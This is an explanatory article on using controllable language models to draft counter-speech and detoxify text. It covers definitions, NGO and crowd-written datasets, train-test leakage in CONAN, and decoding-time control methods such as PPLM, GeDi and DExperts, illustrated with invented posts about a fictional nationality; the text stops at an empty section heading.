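# Controllable language models for counter-speech and detoxification: methods, evaluation and misuse

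## What counter-speech and detoxification are

Counter-speech is a direct reply to hateful or abusive speech, meant to weaken that speech without removing it. Text detoxification means rewriting a toxic message in neutral words while keeping its meaning. Volunteers, moderators and the staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) write counter-speech by hand, and since about 2019 researchers have trained language models to draft it for them. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece by predicting what could come next. Much of the research concerns control, which means getting a model to write politely, without abuse or with some warmth when its training alone would not reliably make it do so.

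### Hate speech, toxicity and counter-speech

Hate speech has no universal legal definition. The United Nations' working definition, given in *Understanding hate speech*, covers any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another identity factor. It excludes attacks on states, public officials or religious doctrines. National laws vary considerably. According to Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026) in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, free-speech law in the United States protects hate speech, while many countries reserve the term for attacks on minorities that incite violence or unrest. Hate speech can also be implicit, such as a stereotype presented as an observation. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues,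 2026) cites content analyses in which implicit hate was more common than explicit hate.

Toxicity concerns how something is said. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API, the most widely used toxicity classifier, defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that the people who labelled the training data used a looser rule, under which a comment had to meet only one of these two conditions. In practice, toxicity is whatever a given classifier or group of raters marks as toxic. Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and whatever replaces it may well mark different comments as toxic.

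Text can be hateful or toxic without being both. A driver's swearing at a cyclist is toxic but not hateful. A courteous paragraph claiming that people of some nationality are born dishonest is hate speech, but a toxicity classifier may not flag it.

The usual starting point is the Dangerous Speech Project's definition of counter-speech in *A toolkit on using counterspeech to tackle online hate speech*: "any direct response to hateful or harmful speech that seeks to undermine it." This definition does not require politeness, though some others do. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate*, a survey of the field by Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues (2024), lists as the most common definition a non-aggressive response that uses evidence, argument or another viewpoint. Obermaier and colleagues, however, count even insults aimed at the perpetrator as counter-speech, though a less effective form of it.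 The broad definition is more useful for building or testing a reply generator because it leaves politeness as a separate property of the reply.

Counter-speech replies can differ in tone and in whom they address, as with this invented post about an invented nationality: "Norlanders are lazy idiots who only come here to live off the rest of us." A polite reply might be, "I can see you're frustrated, but could we discuss this without calling a whole people names?" A factual one might be, "Most Norlanders in this town have jobs, and the council's employment figures are public if you want to check." A supportive reply might address the target instead of the author: "To any Norlanders reading this, plenty of us are glad to have you as neighbours." Researchers have longer lists of such strategies.

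### Three tasks that share a vocabulary

Researchers use "detoxification" for more than one task. In *COUNTERGEDI*, Saha, Singh and colleagues (2022) use it to mean making a generated reply less hostile. In other papers, it means rewriting a user's own message, and in others, stopping a model from producing toxic text in general. A system can do well at any one of these tasks and badly at the others.

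Toxicity avoidance means keeping a model's own output free of toxic wording in any kind of text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced a standard test in which a model writes 25 continuations of a sentence opening and Perspective scores them. Even when the opening was harmless, all five models had a probability near or above one half of producing at least one toxic continuation. In the Norland case, a tester might type "My new neighbours come from Norland and they" and check that no insult follows, so the model has no hateful post to answer. If the tester did feed in the hateful post, a model that agreed with it by writing "Yes, and the council pays their rent too" could pass, because the reply contains no rude word.

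Text detoxification rewrites the post itself. *Detoxifying Toxic Communication* (2026) describes it as a kind of style transfer with unusually strict demands on meaning, since the rewrite should preserve facts, intent and requests. The example post might become "People from Norland do not like to work, and they come here to live at our expense." This removes the insult but keeps the prejudice. Bonaldi and colleagues quote a published pair with the same defect, in which "clown" becomes "guy" and "jewish corruption" becomes "jewish ties".

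The organisers of a 2025 competition in 15 languages avoided the worst of this problem by admitting only sentences that had openly obscene or offensive words but also some neutral content (*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, 2025). *LLM in the Loop* (2025), a paper specifically on hate speech, reports that some toxic texts have no non-toxic paraphrase with the same meaning, which is to be expected when the meaning itself is hateful.

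Writing a non-abusive reply means producing a new text, by a different speaker, that opposes the post. In *Empowering NGOs in Countering Online Hate Messages*, Chung, Tekiroğlu and colleagues (2021) illustrate the need to avoid abuse with two answers to a post claiming that the world would be better without Muslims. The first points to Muslim doctors, scientists and philanthropists. The second calls the post's author stupid and bound for hell. Both oppose the post, but only the first meets the NGOs' guidelines. "Only an idiot would write that about Norlanders" fails for the same reason as the second answer, because it insults the post's author.

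Low toxicity is not enough either. Bonaldi and colleagues quote a reply to a call for killing all Jews that calmly suggested converting them to another religion instead. A toxicity score would probably not distinguish that reply from a good one. Classifiers also make the opposite error. Hartmann and colleagues cite work in which Perspective marked genuine counter-speech as hateful.

### Why people want machine help

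Online hate is common, although survey estimates differ because the questions differ. In a Forsa poll covered in MiGAZIN's *Forsa-Umfrage* (2026), 79 percent of internet users had seen hateful comments. Statistics Austria asked only about the previous three months and got 37 percent in 2025, up from 31 percent in 2023, according to News.at's *Hass im Netz gestiegen* (2026). Obermaier and colleagues cite a study in which only 25 percent of the Germans who saw hate speech online stepped in.

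Chung and colleagues worked with 112 operators at three NGOs in Britain, France and Italy who reply to anti-Muslim posts. Writing a reply from scratch took about 8 minutes, including the search for facts. With a tool that retrieved existing replies to similar posts, the average fell to between 2 and 5 minutes, depending on the country. The operators rewrote the suggestions heavily, so most of the time saved seems to have come from the ideas in them and little from reduced typing.

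The same project counted 108,062 original English-language tweets containing an anti-Muslim keyword or hashtag over roughly eight months. Some of those will have been harmless, or directed against the hashtag, so the figure overstates the work. Answering all of them at 8 minutes each would take about 14,400 hours, or 760 hours for each of the 19 British operators in the test. At 5 minutes it would still take 470 hours each. Suggestions help, but as long as a person checks every reply, that person's time limits how many can be sent. This makes full automation attractive, but Saha and colleagues oppose it and want counter-speakers to take an active part in producing every reply.

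Counter-speech also wears people down. Operators spend hours with hateful material, and Chung and colleagues point to evidence of lasting psychological harm among content moderators who do the same. Many operators use fake profiles for safety. For *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (2024), Mun, Buerger and colleagues interviewed 10 experienced counter-speakers, most of them unpaid, who described exhaustion and hostile push-back. The researchers also surveyed 342 social media users, nearly all in the United States. Of the 330 who had seen hate speech, 31 percent had at some point kept quiet for fear of anger or threats, 22 percent because they did not know what to say, and 21 percent for lack of time.

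But the most common reason by far, given by 73 percent, was that they did not expect a response to have any impact. A drafting tool can help people who lack the time or the words, but it gives that 73 percent no reason to change their minds unless the drafts have an impact, which only experiments on readers and authors can establish.

Another reason for counter-speech is that it answers speech without deleting it. A reply leaves the original post up and restricts nobody. It can also address the large amount of content that is offensive but lawful, which platforms mostly have no legal duty to remove. Deletion is patchy in any case. The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging* reports that about 19 percent of posts flagged by users were removed, compared with about 18 percent of unflagged posts. Text detoxification offers less of this advantage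 because it alters what somebody wrote, and *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* warns that users may see heavy rewriting as censorship.

### How a language model writes, and what control means

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it takes in the hateful post and the reply so far, and computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier token. A formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

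$$P(v \mid \text{post, reply so far}) = \frac{\exp(z_v / T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u / T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that leaves the logits unchanged when it equals 1. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the reply and repeats the process. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

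Suppose the reply so far is "Your comment is", and the vocabulary has only four words instead of the usual tens of thousands. The numbers are invented.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Probability after lowering the logit of "stupid" by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| stupid | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| unfair | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| sad | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

With plain sampling, the model would respond to the same post with an insult in nearly one run out of three. Developers often restrict the sampling. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. At $p = 0.9$ it drops only "sad", so the model can still choose "stupid". A low temperature widens the gaps between logits. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), a study of multilingual counter-speech, used $p = 0.9$ and a temperature of 0.01,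 at which this toy model would write "wrong" practically every time. Such settings make the output more predictable but not kinder. If "stupid" had the highest logit, a temperature that low would produce the insult on almost every run.

An attribute is a property of text, such as politeness, toxicity or joy. Controlling an attribute means shifting the model's probabilities so that text with the wanted attribute becomes more likely, ideally without making the reply less fluent or relevant. The last column of the table shows a crude version of this, done by hand for a single word. A usable controller has to account for context, because a blanket penalty on "stupid" would also block "nobody here is stupid". Prompt instructions or further training can produce a similar shift.

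A model trained without such control learns to produce replies like those in its training data, and its training objective does not account for the tone a particular post calls for. If the data come from social media, some of the replies will be insults; Bonaldi and colleagues reproduce one that answers a sexual threat with a taunt about the poster's mother. If paid crowd-workers wrote the replies, many will simply tell the poster to stop using a slur. Bonaldi and colleagues also report two studies in which larger, prompted models produced generic denunciations, comments or corrections when the prompt gave no specific direction.

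*COUNTERGEDI* shows how much the training data affected the tone an operator would get by default. Saha and colleagues trained the same dialogue model, DialoGPT, on different collections of replies. Before they added any control, a politeness classifier with a scale from 0 to 7 rated its replies 3.91 after training on replies by NGO experts and 5.24 after training on crowd-workers' replies to Reddit posts.

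Neither default will suit every case. The person who wrote the Norland post may be repeating something heard at work, and a patient question might lead them to reconsider. A Norlander reading the thread may prefer solidarity to a patient conversation with that person. Most systems have little information for choosing between these responses because, according to *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), they work mainly from the toxic message and pay limited attention to the surrounding conversation or the user they are answering. Saha and colleagues therefore want the counter-speaker to choose the tone.

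### The decisions, in order

Somebody who builds such a system, or has to judge one, faces roughly this sequence:

1. Decide whether the job is a reply, a rewrite or general toxicity avoidance. For a reply, settle whom it addresses and what it should do, and find example replies that do it.
2. Choose a method of control (a prompt, further training, or a change to the probabilities during writing) and how hard to push, since a strong push can cost fluency.
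3. Choose how to score the output, by automatic measures, human raters or another language model, and find out what each of them misses.
4. Test whether the replies change what people go on to write or believe. No score computed from the text alone can settle that.
5. Decide what to release, to whom, and with how much human review. Raising the logit of "stupid" by 2 takes no more skill than lowering it, and lifts its probability from 31 to 77 percent.

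## Deciding what the reply should do, and choosing example data

### Whom the reply is for

A public reply to a hateful post can reach the person who wrote it, the people it attacks, and the bystanders who see the thread. Most counter-speakers write for the bystanders. *Counterspeech*, a review of the research (Buerger, 2024), reports that changing the original poster's mind is very difficult and was not the main goal of most counter-speakers interviewed. Many hope to sway a "movable middle" of people with moderate views, or to get others who already agree with them to speak up.

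What counts as success depends on the reply's audience. Benesch, Ruths and colleagues (2016) based their guide, *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, on a study of spontaneous replies on Twitter. They consider a reply to have worked on the person who posted the hate if that person apologises, recants, or deletes the tweet or the account. Signs of success with bystanders are a long conversation that stays civil, or other people joining in against the hate. The study focused mostly on the people posting hate because they were easier to study, although the researchers thought the effects on bystanders might be larger. *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (2024) similarly measures how uncivil the conversation becomes after the reply and whether the person who posted the hate returns to it. The second measure is hard to interpret because someone who stays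 away may have reconsidered or just moved to another thread.

None of these measures covers the people attacked. Buerger describes an experiment in which 362 Muslims in Germany read an Islamophobic statement, and some also read a reply opposing it. The statement made them feel that their religious identity was under threat whether or not there was a reply. But those who saw a reply said they would be less likely to respond hatefully themselves, a benefit that counting deleted posts would miss.

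The writer of a post and the people it attacks may want different things from a reply. For example, answering the Norland post with "I understand why you're fed up" might keep its writer talking but hurt a Norlander who reads it.

### The main strategies

Most lists of strategies go back to Benesch and colleagues' work on Twitter. The replies below to the Norland post are invented. The last column is a rough judgement, since few experiments have compared strategies across audiences.

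| Strategy | Possible reply | Reader it mainly suits |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | "Most Norlanders here have jobs. The council publishes the figures." | Bystanders who do not know |
| Empathy | "My rent went up too, and I'm angry. I don't think Norlanders set it." | The author |
| Warning of consequences | "This is public and has your name on it. Your boss can read it." | The author |
| Humour | "My Norland neighbour starts work at five. I'll ask her to be lazier." | Bystanders |
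| Denouncing | "Calling a whole people idiots is bigotry." | Bystanders, and authors who would hate to be thought bigots |
| Questioning | "Which Norlanders do you know who live off you?" | The author and bystanders |
| Support for the target | "To Norlanders reading this: I'm sorry you had to see it. You belong here." | The people attacked |

These categories overlap, because a question can contain a fact and a denunciation can be funny. In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced 20 strategies from earlier work to three separate choices, which give eight combinations: whether the reply is a question, whether its tone is positive or negative, and whether it appeals to reason or to feeling. This is more convenient than a flat list for building a generator, because each choice can become its own instruction or control. In the paper's study of bystanders, appeals to reason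 did relatively well.

Benesch and colleagues recommend warnings, empathy, humour, images, and calling a post racist or misogynist where it is, and they give an example of each. When students attacked their university's chancellor with racist and misogynist tweets, alumni warned them that employers could read the tweets, and many students deleted theirs. A man who had abused the new Miss America apologised two days after other users called him a racist.

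They advise against hostility and insults, which can harden the views of the post's author and discourage other people from joining in. They also advise against harassment, including mass pile-ons and attempts to get someone fired. This leaves only a small difference between a warning and a threat. A reply can warn the author that "your boss can read it", but "I've sent it to your boss" is the sort of punishment they reject. A reply can also call the post racist without calling its author names.

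They discourage fact-checking when the aim is to influence the author, because people with entrenched views tend to explain the facts away. They accept that facts may help an uninformed audience, but consider this hard to prove.

The guide is a sensible starting point, but the evidence behind it is thin. It comes from a qualitative study of one platform, with no comparison group to show what the same users would have done without a reply. Benesch and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether warnings have a lasting effect on anyone's behaviour.

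### Showing an emotion and supporting a person

"Empathy" can mean warmth towards the person posting abuse or concern for the people attacked. In one of Benesch and colleagues' examples, a Twitter user answered a stream of racial slurs with messages such as "still wishing you love" until the other person apologised. These replies were generous to the person posting the slurs, but they may not have comforted a Black reader of the thread.

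A generated reply can also express an emotion without being kind to anyone. Saha and colleagues trained their emotion controls on posts labelled with the emotion they expressed. They reasoned that sadness could help a reply side with the people attacked and that joy could make it more positive. But their published examples include two replies to a post containing a slur for disabled people. The joyful one includes "we hope you have fun! mwahaha peace out and cool weather." The sad one says that the post "makes you sound uneducated. how sad."

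An emotion classifier might well score both replies highly, yet neither mentions disabled people. A supportive reply would have to speak to them or about them, recognise that the slur hurts, and take their side, but it need not express joy. Disabled readers are the natural judges of whether it worked, and an emotion score is a poor substitute for asking them.

### Who wrote the example replies

Real counter-speech is rare in bulk collections of posts. Bonaldi and colleagues list a set of 20,000 tweets with 116 instances of counter-speech and a Reddit set of 27,494 entries with 220. Many real replies are also abusive, and publishing activists' words can help hostile readers find their accounts. So the best-known training sets consist of replies that people wrote specifically for them.

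*CONAN* (Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2019) was the first large expert-written dataset, and involved more than 100 operators from NGOs in Britain, France and Italy. NGO staff invented short anti-Muslim messages, and operators wrote up to five replies to each, producing 4,078 pairs of message and reply. Assistants then wrote two paraphrases of every message and attached the same replies to them, which tripled the number of pairs. In English, 136 messages became 408, and 1,288 pairs became 3,864.

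The operators followed NGO guidelines that call for credible evidence and care with sarcasm. Facts account for 38 percent of the strategy labels on the English replies, questions for 12 percent, humour for 8 percent and warnings for none. Benesch and colleagues recommend warnings and consider fact-checking weak at influencing people who post hate speech, but a model trained on this set gets many examples of fact-checking and almost none of warnings. That may be fine for a tool aimed at bystanders. Support for the target has no label, and the nearest one, affiliation, accounts for 1 percent.

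For *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech* (2019), Qian, Bethke and colleagues used hate keywords to find conversations on Reddit and on Gab, a social network that many people had moved to after Twitter blocked them. On Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, 926 workers marked the hateful posts and wrote replies of up to 140 characters. The hateful posts are real, but nobody posted the workers' replies.

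To get expert-like replies about more groups at lower cost, Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, built Multi-target CONAN. Twenty NGO experts supplied 880 pairs of hateful messages and replies. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on these pairs and used it to generate new ones. Three trained interns rejected, edited or accepted the new pairs, and the researchers retrained the model on the growing collection. The interns also had to check facts. For example, they changed a claim that hate crimes had fallen to one that they had almost doubled.

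These datasets don't let an operator request a particular type of reply, such as a question or a denunciation. Gupta, Desai and colleagues (2023), in *Counterspeeches up my sleeve!*, therefore built IntentCONAN, whose replies each have one of five intents: informative, denouncing, questioning, positive or humorous. It averaged about two replies per message, unevenly spread, and many were very short.

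In *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF*, Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2024) expanded IntentCONAN into IntentCONANv2, which has one reply of each intent for every message. They dropped humour because it is subjective and often came out vague or offensive. They also raised the average length from 26 to 41 tokens because they considered longer replies more comprehensive. That is debatable, since a good question or joke is often short.

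All of these datasets stop after one reply. *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering* (Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues, 2022) introduces DIALOCONAN, which contains more than 3,000 invented multi-turn dialogues between a hateful user and an NGO operator.

| Dataset | Hateful messages | Replies | Languages | Groups attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
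| CONAN, before paraphrasing | 248, invented | 4,078, by NGO operators | English, French, Italian | Muslims |
| Reddit set | 5,257, real | 10,243, by crowd-workers | English | Various |
| Gab set | 14,614, real | 31,487, by crowd-workers | English | Various |
| Multi-target CONAN | Invented, mostly by GPT-2 | About 5,000, mostly edited GPT-2 drafts | English | Muslims, Jews, women, migrants, LGBT+ people, disabled people, people of colour and others |
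| IntentCONANv2 | 3,488 | 13,952, four per message | English | Much the same, plus refugees and Asian people |

Later datasets include more languages. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity describe CONAN-EUS, a machine translation of CONAN into Basque and Spanish that professionals corrected, and ML-MTCONAN-KN, a set of 2,384 items in Basque, English, Italian and Spanish. They also cover work in Hindi, Bengali and Indian English.

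### What a model picks up from the data

A model learns to repeat the stock phrases in its example replies, and the crowd-workers used many of them. After removing duplicates, Qian and colleagues had 7,641 different replies on Reddit, about a quarter fewer than the total. One familiar reply asks people to stop using a slur, but Buerger cites two experiments in which scolding people for their tone did not make the discussion more civil and mainly led to more scolding.

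Expert seeds reduce this problem, but it can return. Over four rounds of Fanton and colleagues' procedure, the share of drafts that the interns accepted without changes rose from 1.5 to 10.9 percent, while the new material became more repetitive. The rise was partly because the model had learned to produce safe replies. The unchanged drafts were often formulaic, along the lines of "you cannot say this about an entire religion." Adding outside arguments and posts made the drafts more varied again, but they needed more editing.

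Even the broader datasets cover groups unevenly. In IntentCONANv2, 914 messages attack Muslims, 70 attack refugees and 29 attack Asian people. A model may write fluent nonsense about a group that is rare in its training data. Fanton and colleagues' GPT-2 produced an attack on "muggleborns", a group from the Harry Potter books, and replied that they were "almost certainly not the case."

English also dominates the datasets. Of the 20 in Bonaldi and colleagues' survey, 17 include English and 15 are only in English. Translation helps only up to a point, because arguments depend on where they are made. One French pair in CONAN is about whether the veil is compatible with *laïcité*, the French form of state secularism. It translates easily into English, but few people in Britain are debating that question.

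Using invented hate messages protects the operators and lets researchers share the full text. But these messages are short, typical and mostly explicit, whereas real posts rely on slang, allusion and earlier posts in the thread. Chung and colleagues tested this gap by using a simple word-matching program to retrieve replies from CONAN to 100 real hateful tweets. Their judges agreed that the reply was very relevant in only 18 percent of cases, or 27 percent when the program could also use the paraphrases, though this was partly because the program was crude. Samples of real hate are also biased when researchers collect them by keyword, because searching for slurs misses posts such as a polite paragraph calling foreigners dishonest.

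### When training and test data overlap

Developers normally hold back part of a dataset to test how the model handles messages it has not seen. This can easily go wrong with CONAN. Saha and colleagues randomly split its 3,864 English pairs, using 80 percent for training and 10 percent each for validation (checking progress during training) and testing. If they drew individual pairs, as their description suggests, most of the test material was not new to the model.

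Suppose that $k$ pairs share the same message or the same reply, and that one of them lands in the test data. Each of the others has roughly a 20 percent chance of missing the training data, so

$$P(\text{no other copy in training}) \approx 0.2^{\,k-1}$$

The 408 messages average about nine pairs each. If a test pair's message has exactly nine, the chance that none of the other eight is in the training data is about 1 in 390,000. The replies leak too, because each occurs three times, once with the original message and once with each paraphrase. The chance that a test reply is absent from training is therefore $0.2^2$, or 4 percent. Of some 386 test pairs, about 371 would have a reply that also appears word for word in the training data.

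This mostly inflates scores for similarity to the human reply, because a model can do well by remembering replies. It matters less when comparing two versions of a model that had the same training, because both benefit equally. The Reddit and Gab sets carry a similar risk. Saha and colleagues made 14,223 pairs from the Reddit data, which has only 10,243 replies, so some replies must appear in more than one pair.

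The remedy is to split by original message, keeping each message's paraphrases and all their replies in the same portion. English CONAN has 136 original messages to divide, which leaves about 14 for testing, whereas IntentCONANv2 has 740 test messages. Within each of IntentCONANv2's training, validation and test portions, the four intents have the same number of replies, as one would expect if Hengle and colleagues kept the four replies to each message together.

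## Steering a model while it writes: discriminators and expert models

Decoding-time control changes the tone that a model learned from its example replies, without retraining it. At each step, a separate program alters the next-token probabilities before the controlled model, called the base model, picks a token.

Three methods established the approach: PPLM in 2019, GeDi in 2020 and DExperts in 2021. All three teams worked mainly with GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and wanted to avoid retraining a model of that size for every new attribute. PPLM and GeDi both start from the same identity:

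$$P(x \mid a) \propto P(x)\,P(a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a text and $a$ is an attribute such as politeness. The base model gives $P(x)$, the probability of the text, and a much smaller model can give $P(a \mid x)$, the probability that the text is polite. Using $P(a \mid x)$ is difficult because the program needs it before choosing the next token, and there are tens of thousands of candidates.

### PPLM: changing the hidden states

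Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, got round this by working inside the base model. As GPT-2 writes, it stores a set of numbers for each earlier token, and every later prediction depends on them. PPLM changes these stored numbers, called $H$, in three stages:

1. The base model runs as usual, and a small classifier reads its internal state and estimates how likely the text is to have the attribute.
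2. The program works backwards from that estimate to find the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each stored number so that the estimate rises. It moves them a little way and repeats this 3 to 10 times.
3. The base model predicts the next token again from the altered numbers, and the program samples from that prediction.

The update in the second stage is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log P(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log P(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

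where $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the program evens out large and small gradients. The classifier can be tiny, with about a thousand parameters per attribute. For controlling a topic, a list of words will do.

Without constraints, this quickly produces odd text that still gets a high classifier score. So Dathathri and colleagues added a penalty for moving the predictions far from the original ones, then blended the altered and original probabilities. They could also generate several passages and keep the one with the best classifier score.

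That last step, selection, improved both tone and fluency. Human raters found the intended positive or negative tone in 19 percent of plain GPT-2 passages, 40 percent with the updates alone, and 74 percent with updates and selection. The updates alone lowered the fluency rating from 3.5 to 2.8 out of 5, and selection raised it to 3.3.

To reduce toxicity, they used a toxicity classifier instead and steered the model against its gradient. On strings designed to provoke racist output, the share of toxic passages fell from 64 to 5 percent. Ordinary openings gave mixed results. The share fell from 10 to 6 percent for "Asians" and from 12 to 4 percent for "Jews", but rose from 8 to 10 percent for "Blacks".

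PPLM's main problem was speed, since every token required several runs forwards and backwards through a large model.

### GeDi: Bayes' rule for every next token

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare et al., 2020) steers a model with a generative discriminator, a small language model trained on labelled text. For every possible next token, the discriminator estimates how likely the text is to have a given attribute. This takes two runs per token, whereas an ordinary classifier would need tens of thousands because it would have to read each candidate continuation separately.

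During training, each text carries its label at the front, so the small model learns to predict one way after "non-toxic" and another way after "toxic". Call the wanted class $c$ and the unwanted class $\bar c$. One run with each label gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary under both classes. The probability of the whole text so far under class $c$ is the product

$$P(x_{1:t} \mid c) = \prod_{j=1}^{t} P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c)$$

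and Bayes' rule turns the two products into a class probability:

$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c)}{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c) + P(\bar c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid \bar c)}$$

All the factors except the last are left over from earlier steps, so the program can classify every candidate token with simple arithmetic.

In practice, Krause and colleagues raise both products to the power $s/t$, where $t$ is the number of tokens so far and $s$ is a scale learned in training. Without this exponent, the evidence would accumulate with each token, and after a few dozen tokens the class probability would often be close to 0 or 1 whatever came next.

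The class probability then reweights the base model's prediction:

$$P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,P(c \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

The exponent $\omega$ is the control strength. At zero the base model is unchanged, and higher values penalise unwanted tokens more.

GeDi also ranks the candidate tokens by class probability and keeps the fewest from the top whose reweighted probabilities add up to at least $\rho$. It keeps any other token whose class probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, because there is no reason to drop a word that is almost certainly fine. All remaining tokens get a probability of zero. The usual settings were $\omega = 30$, $\rho = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.8$.

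A language model trained only to predict text tends to be a mediocre classifier, so Krause and colleagues trained theirs on two losses at once:

$$L = \lambda L_g + (1 - \lambda) L_d$$

The generative loss $L_g$ is the average of $-\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$ over the training text. It falls as the model gets better at predicting each token from the label and the preceding words. The discriminative loss $L_d$ is the average of $-\log P(c \mid x)$ for the correct label. It falls as the model gets better at telling the classes apart. Training for tone and toxicity used $\lambda = 0.6$.

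Comparing two classes also helps keep the topic of the training data out of the generated text. A model trained on film reviews gives film words a high probability under both labels, so those words largely cancel out, leaving mostly the difference in tone. Raters thought 55 to 61 percent of passages looked like film reviews when the small model wrote positive text by itself from the openings of book chapters, compared with 2 percent when it only guided GPT-2. This matters for counter-speech because labelled examples of the right tone often come from text other than replies to hate.

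GeDi's toxicity guide sometimes ended text in mid-sentence, probably because a finished text can no longer turn toxic. Krause and colleagues fixed this by setting a higher prior probability that the text was non-toxic, which also meant raising $\tau$ to 0.97.

GeDi was much faster than PPLM. GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token by itself, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM, so a 40-token reply would take about 2 seconds, 4 seconds and 2 minutes, respectively. GeDi was therefore fast enough for an operator waiting for a draft. Saha and colleagues later used it to steer counter-speech.

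### DExperts: adding and subtracting logits

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the step of computing a class probability. They trained two small language models, an expert on text with the wanted attribute and an anti-expert on text with the unwanted one, and used the difference between them directly:

$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})\right)$$

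Here $z_t$ holds the base model's logits, $z_t^{+}$ the expert's and $z_t^{-}$ the anti-expert's, and $\alpha$ is the control strength. In terms of probabilities, the same rule is

$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P^{+}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^{-}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A token does well if it is plausible to the base model and more likely under the expert than under the anti-expert.

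The ratio can be very large for a rare token that the anti-expert almost never predicts, even if the token makes no sense in context. Before applying the adjustment, Liu and colleagues therefore keep only the base model's most probable tokens, for example those that nucleus sampling would keep at $p = 0.9$, and set the logits of all the others to minus infinity. The experts can then reorder only the tokens that remain.

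For toxicity, the anti-expert learned from about 160,000 public comments that at least half of the human raters called toxic, and the expert learned from 1.4 million that no rater called toxic. With only about 650 comments and about three minutes of training on one graphics processor, DExperts still reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. A group that wants to steer a model away from a particular kind of abuse could plausibly collect that many examples itself.

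### One word under both rules

In this example, the reply to the Norland post again reads "Your comment is" so far, but the vocabulary now has only three words. The input probabilities are invented. The wanted and unwanted columns serve both as GeDi's two class-conditional predictions and as the predictions of the expert and anti-expert. The example gives the two classes equal priors and uses no length scaling or filtering.

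| Next token | Base model | Wanted class | Unwanted class | GeDi, ω = 1 | GeDi, ω = 2 | DExperts, α = 1 | DExperts, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| wrong | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| welcome | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

For GeDi, the class probability of "stupid" is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 0.14, compared with 0.57 for "wrong" and 0.83 for "welcome". Multiplying these by the base probabilities gives 0.071, 0.171 and 0.167, and dividing each result by their sum gives the column for $\omega = 1$. For DExperts, the ratios of wanted to unwanted probability are 0.17, 1.33 and 5. Multiplying these by the base probabilities gives 0.083, 0.4 and 1.0, which must also be divided by their sum.

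DExperts favours "welcome" much more strongly than GeDi does because its multiplier has no upper limit. If $r$ is the ratio of a token's probability under the wanted class to its probability under the unwanted class, DExperts multiplies the token's original probability by $r^{\alpha}$, while GeDi multiplies it by $(r/(1+r))^{\omega}$, which never exceeds 1. The two multipliers are nearly equal for bad tokens when $\alpha$ equals $\omega$, because $r$ is small. For good tokens, GeDi's multiplier levels off, so GeDi mainly suppresses bad words, whereas DExperts also promotes the words most typical of the wanted class.

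Krause and colleagues could use a control strength as high as 30 because length scaling weakens the evidence from any single token. If the word is the twentieth, the first nineteen fit both classes equally well and $s = 1$, then $\omega = 30$ gives 0.11, 0.32 and 0.57. This penalizes "stupid" less than $\omega = 2$ does without scaling.

But "Your comment is welcome" is a bad answer to the Norland post. It is the most polite of the three options, but also the only one that accepts the insult. At $\omega = 1$, GeDi's filter with its usual settings would remove "wrong", because "welcome" alone has more than the required 0.2 of the probability. Both methods steer towards an attribute without any information about the reply's purpose. Opposition to the post has to come from the base model, and strong control can override that opposition.

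### What the toxicity tests measured

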